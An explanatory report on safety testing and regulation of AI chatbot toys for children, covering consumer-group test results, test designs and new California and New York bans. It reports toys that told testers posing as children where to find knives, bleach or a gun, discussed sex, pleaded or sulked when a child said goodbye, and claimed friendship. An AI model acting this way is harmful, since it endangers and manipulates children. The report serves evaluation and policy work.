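Testers look for dangerous replies by posing as a child. They bring up knives, medicines, bodies and death, both at the start of a session and after a long ordinary chat, because filters can weaken as a conversation goes on. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, saw this happen in two of the seven chatbot toys it tested for its 2026 toy report. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexual advice and suggested where to look for bleach and plastic bags.

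The bunny had also failed in 2025, and the company then promised a rigorous review. Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy, improved. In 2025 it talked at length about sex, and FoloToy suspended sales. In 2026 it cut such conversations off, even in longer chats. So a company can fix this problem, but a buyer needs a retest to know whether it has.

TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports on separate tests by NBC News. A plush cat for children as young as three described firing squads and massacres, and the GoLabs panda explained where a gun might be in a home and mentioned a lockbox key.

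For the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media's researchers talked to Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children, including risky advice and material on self-harm and drugs. They mixed free play with questions meant to probe sensitive topics, so a child who asks for a story about a bear would probably hear far fewer such replies.

Common Sense Media contrasts the 27% with its poll, in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the two figures aren't comparable, because 27% is a share of test replies and 4% is a share of families. The poll's more telling result is that 33% of those parents weren't sure, which suggests that many of them don't hear the conversations.

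There is no agreed pass mark for AI toys. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that the Cambridge researchers who observed under-fives with the toys have called for safety standards, and that Curio, which makes Grem, said it supports clearer ones, including independent evaluation. The obvious target is zero dangerous replies, and checking whether a device meets it takes many test conversations. If a device has no failures in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty conversations without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 10%, and 300 give about 1%.

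A low rate of dangerous replies adds up with daily use at home. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a child who hears 50 replies a day has a 78% chance of hearing at least one dangerous reply within 30 days.

### When the child says goodbye

A company that earns more when children use its device for longer has a reason to make leaving difficult. To test for this, testers can say goodbye in ten different ways, at the beginning, middle and end of a story, and count the replies that include a plea to stay, sound sad or start a new topic.

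PIRG tested four toys in 2025, which Data Privacy and Security Insider lists as Curio's Grok rocket, Kumma, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Two of the toys at times discouraged the testers from leaving, according to PIRG's report as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the 2026 report found toys acting upset when a child had to go.

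A reasonable pass mark is that the device always says goodbye in one short sentence and then stops. It could offer once to finish the page, but saying "Bear will be lonely without you" would fail the test.

The device should also bring in an adult when the child needs one. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes an AI stuffed toy that ran out of battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger, and the child began searching the house alone. The toy could have avoided this by telling the child to ask a grown-up to charge it.

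### Claims to feelings and friendship

Testers can ask the device whether it is alive, loves the child and will miss her, and note any such claims it makes unprompted. Common Sense Media found that the three toys encouraged attachment by remembering conversations, using the child's name and presenting themselves as friends or companions. Some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's fondness for the toy puts pressure on her parents to pay. In the organisation's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% explicitly did not.

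New York's October law on chatbot features, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes close to setting a pass mark for safety tests. It covers outputs "at any point" in an interaction that suggest the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, so a single such output may break the law.

Stories make this harder to judge because characters have feelings. "Bear was cold and sad" is narration, but an agent that speaks as Bear and says "I was cold and sad" may be presenting itself as a living character, which the law also covers. A cautious designer would have a narrator tell the story and keep the agent's own voice separate.

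### Biased or wrong stories

Asking a toy whether girls can be doctors is a weak test of bias. Common Sense Media found that the toys usually rejected obvious stereotypes, and it rated fairness a moderate risk, the lowest of its eight ratings. But a toy that rejects a stereotype when asked about it might still make nearly every doctor in its stories a man.

A better test is to request 100 stories about a doctor and 100 about a nurse, then count the men and women in each role. If men and women were equally likely to be cast as the doctor, about 40 to 60 of the 100 doctors would be women in 95% of tests. The same method works for names, accents and who gets rescued. No published standard sets the right balance, so the company has to decide.

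Factual errors are easier to count. Common Sense Media found confident wrong answers about science and history, and NBC News found toys sold as spelling aids that misspelled common words. For a reading partner, the most useful check is to ask 50 questions about each book, including some with false premises ("Why did Bear eat the heron?"), and compare the answers with the text. A partner that accepts a false premise may teach the child a plot that isn't in the book.

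### Recordings and reused voices

Checking what a device records takes different skills. A technician can monitor its network traffic to see when and where it sends audio, while someone else reads the privacy policy and asks the company to delete a test child's data. To pass, a device should at least send nothing until someone wakes it and have a working privacy mode, and deleted recordings should be gone from every company that received them.

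In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also took photos of a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker claims prevents this. According to Common Sense Media, AI toys collect voice recordings, transcripts and behavioural data, and companies often share this data with others or use it to train models. Of the parents it polled, 42% wanted no data saved, and 27% were comfortable with data being saved if they could view and delete it.

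More than 155 child-safety groups and experts wrote in a letter that some of the toys on Amazon could copy a family member's voice, Daily Voice reports. A grandmother's cloned voice could make a story more appealing to a child, but it could also make the child trust whatever the toy says next.

### What children believe about a talking agent

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies, published from 2022 to 2025, of people under 18 using language-model chatbots. It identifies four features that encourage anthropomorphism: a human-like persona, supportive companionship, help that adapts to the child, and a non-human body or character.

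The third of these is awkward for designers of reading partners, because adapting to the child is the main reason to use a language model instead of a recording. Jayathilake and Ma also argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children see a chatbot as human-like, so removing the face won't solve the problem.

The review groups children's interactions with the chatbot into five themes. Children formed various social ties, tested social boundaries and showed what the review calls dual consciousness about what the chatbot was. They also explained breakdowns in human terms. One four-year-old, for example, thought ELLA didn't want to talk to him. An agent that plainly tells children when its speech recognition has failed could make such misunderstandings less likely.

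These themes show what can happen, but not how often it happens or what causes it. The review covers small children through to teenagers, and evidence about 16-year-olds confiding in chatbots is a poor guide to how three-year-olds use a toy bear. One researcher extracted the findings and a second checked them, which is less reliable than having two people extract them independently.

Evidence on attachment is even thinner. Common Sense Media tested how the toys behave, using adult testers and accounts set to ages 6 to 13, but did not measure whether children became attached. Its firmest advice is that children five and under should avoid AI toys altogether, because it says they can't reliably tell AI from real people, but it didn't test accounts set to those ages.

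Shah and Murphy-Reuter saw two children, aged five and six, name an AI toy Gremmy, tie a bow on its ear and put it in a doll's bed. Children do the same with ordinary stuffed animals, but Gremmy replied, and one child later mentioned something she had learned from it.

They also report that only 5.26% of the research in a set of more than 30 documents, probably two of 38, examined attachment or relationships with AI. The documents were policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the figure is a better measure of what organisations publish about children and AI than of the scientific literature.

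By contrast, children in ELLA's home trial skipped about two days in eight, which doesn't look like dependence. But a trial of ten children over eight days could not reveal a rare or slow-growing problem. Jayathilake and Ma list long-term studies among the most urgent needs. Until someone compares children with and without such toys over a year or more, it is reasonable to treat attachment as likely in some children and harm from it as plausible but undemonstrated. The case against letting a toy claim to be a friend doesn't depend on the results of such a study, because the claim is false and most parents don't want it.

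### Two state bans on chatbot toys

California was the first to act, with a ban that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) prohibits making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16, and a companion chatbot as AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The chatbot definition excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

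New York followed on 24 November. The New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bars anyone from making, distributing or selling a children's toy that contains an "AI companion". It takes effect 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, and expires five years later. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. Hughes reports that it applies to toys for children aged 12 and under.

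The text is narrower than the ban on conversational toys that news reports describe. It takes its definition of an AI companion from the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025). That section describes a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Because "and" joins the three features, a toy apparently needs all of them to meet the definition.

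A reading robot that forgets each session and talks only about the book should therefore be legal in New York. The legal risk is greater in California, where the definition depends on what the chatbot is capable of, and a friendly robot that a child talks to every night might meet it. Courts haven't tested either state's definition, so a company selling such a robot would need a lawyer's opinion.

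### New York's rules on what a chatbot can say

The October law matters more for story apps because it applies to the conversation rather than the object. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in text or speech. It lists twelve features that companies can't offer to people under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Companies must also check every user's age before offering these features. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that they need more than one way to check, including at least one that doesn't rely on a government ID.

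Several of the twelve features overlap with good reading practice:

- Memory. An agent can't use personal matters that it learned from the user in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Asking "Remember when you left your glove on the bus?" would be risky if the girl had told it about the glove last week.
- Questions about feelings. Unprompted questions about the user's emotions are out, so "How did you feel when you lost it?" is probably unlawful, while "How did Bear feel?" probably isn't.
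- Opinions. StoryMate's agreement that cinnamon cookies taste awful looks like a personal opinion, which the law also forbids.
- Flattery. "What a clever girl!" after a wrong answer could count, and feedback that explains the answer is safer.

Storytelling devices can still ask recall questions about the book, and questions about the child's life that don't ask how she feels or draw on an old conversation. Most of the dialogue designs in earlier trials could comply with small changes. The exception is a toy that uses stored conversations to adapt to a child over months. Adapting this way might teach her better, but the toy would have to use records of her vocabulary instead of records of her life. The attorney general can write further rules, which may settle some of these issues.

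*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), an older statute, also requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a long one. A four-year-old may not understand the notice, so the agent also needs to answer honestly when she asks whether it is human.

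California has gone further on checks. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the state now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit.

### Privacy and toy rules in the US, EU and UK

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13, including recordings of the child's voice. A company doesn't need consent for a recording that it uses only to respond to the child's request, doesn't disclose and deletes immediately. An app that sends recordings to another company's speech or language model may not qualify for this exception. The Federal Trade Commission tightened the rule in 2025, so companies now need separate consent for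 most sharing with third parties and can't keep children's data indefinitely.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's consent if the child is under 16, though countries can lower this limit to as young as 13. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. From August 2030, a new toy safety regulation will also require toy makers to assess risks to children's mental health.

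In the UK, children can consent to the use of their data from age 13. The Information Commissioner's Office's Children's Code applies to online services that children are likely to use, including connected toys, and calls for high-privacy settings by default. The Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 deal mainly with physical, chemical and electrical hazards, so a toy that gives children bad advice could still comply.

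The table assumes that each device uses a language-model agent.

| Rule | Story app on a tablet | Smart speaker | Reading robot or toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California toy ban | No | Not an ordinary one | Yes, if it is for play and can sustain a relationship |
| New York toy ban | No | No, unless it is a children's toy | Only if it does all three things in the definition |
| New York October law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
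| US children's privacy rule | Yes, if aimed at under-13s | Yes, for children's services or known child users | Yes, if aimed at under-13s |
| EU and UK data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU and UK toy safety rules | No | No, unless it is a toy | Yes, if it is for play |

A scripted agent falls outside the October law, which covers only generative AI, but the privacy rules still apply if it records the child.

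### Whether a moratorium is the right response

Supporters of a pause rely mostly on the test results. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, argues that toys on sale lack proper guardrails for the children they are meant for. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research, adds that AI companies build the underlying models for adults and leave toy makers to make them safe. The Alilo bunny's second failure supports her point, because a year of public attention had not fixed the toy.

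Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, also argues in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that AI toys create false trust and displace human contact. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) cites a rule that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy. Many AI toys probably break this rule, but designers can limit how much an agent says.

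Some of the evidence in the debate applies poorly to toys. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet on the California bill, describes a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot. The case is a strong reason to regulate companion chatbots for teenagers, but it is much weaker evidence about story robots for preschoolers, which carry different risks.

The main objection is that a ban treats carefully and carelessly made products alike. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage investment. Kumma's improvement gives the objection some support, since a toy that meets the definition is illegal even if it has been tested and repaired. Newsom had vetoed an earlier chatbot bill because he thought it would unintentionally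 ban such products for children, according to CapRadio.

However, no trial has shown that a talking toy improves general language skill, so the benefit that the bans would deny children is still hypothetical. A family that wants an AI story can also still use an app. This makes the bans less protective, because an app can run the same model as the toy. The October law therefore probably protects children more than either toy ban does.

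Retailers' decisions may make part of the debate over bans moot. In late November, Amazon said it would restrict AI toys where the law prohibits them. By 3 December it was pulling many of them and introducing strict controls on future ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). Retailers can evidently act without a ban, though Amazon did so only after a critical letter, bad press and two state laws.

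The bans could do the most unnecessary damage to research. New York's ban has no research exemption and covers manufacturing and distributing, so a university that built a companion-like robot and lent it to 50 families could be at legal risk. California's definition excludes bots used only for "internal research", but the phrase appears in a list of office uses and may not protect a laboratory. Researchers can still study apps, smart speakers, scripted agents and robots that stick to the book's content, which include most of the designs that have helped children understand stories.

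The bans make it harder to study robots that remember a child and act as her friend. Nobody knows the long-term effects of these features, and without such studies, lawmakers could know little more after a five-year pause than they do now. An exemption for trials with ethics approval, informed parents and no sales would allow this research at little risk to children.
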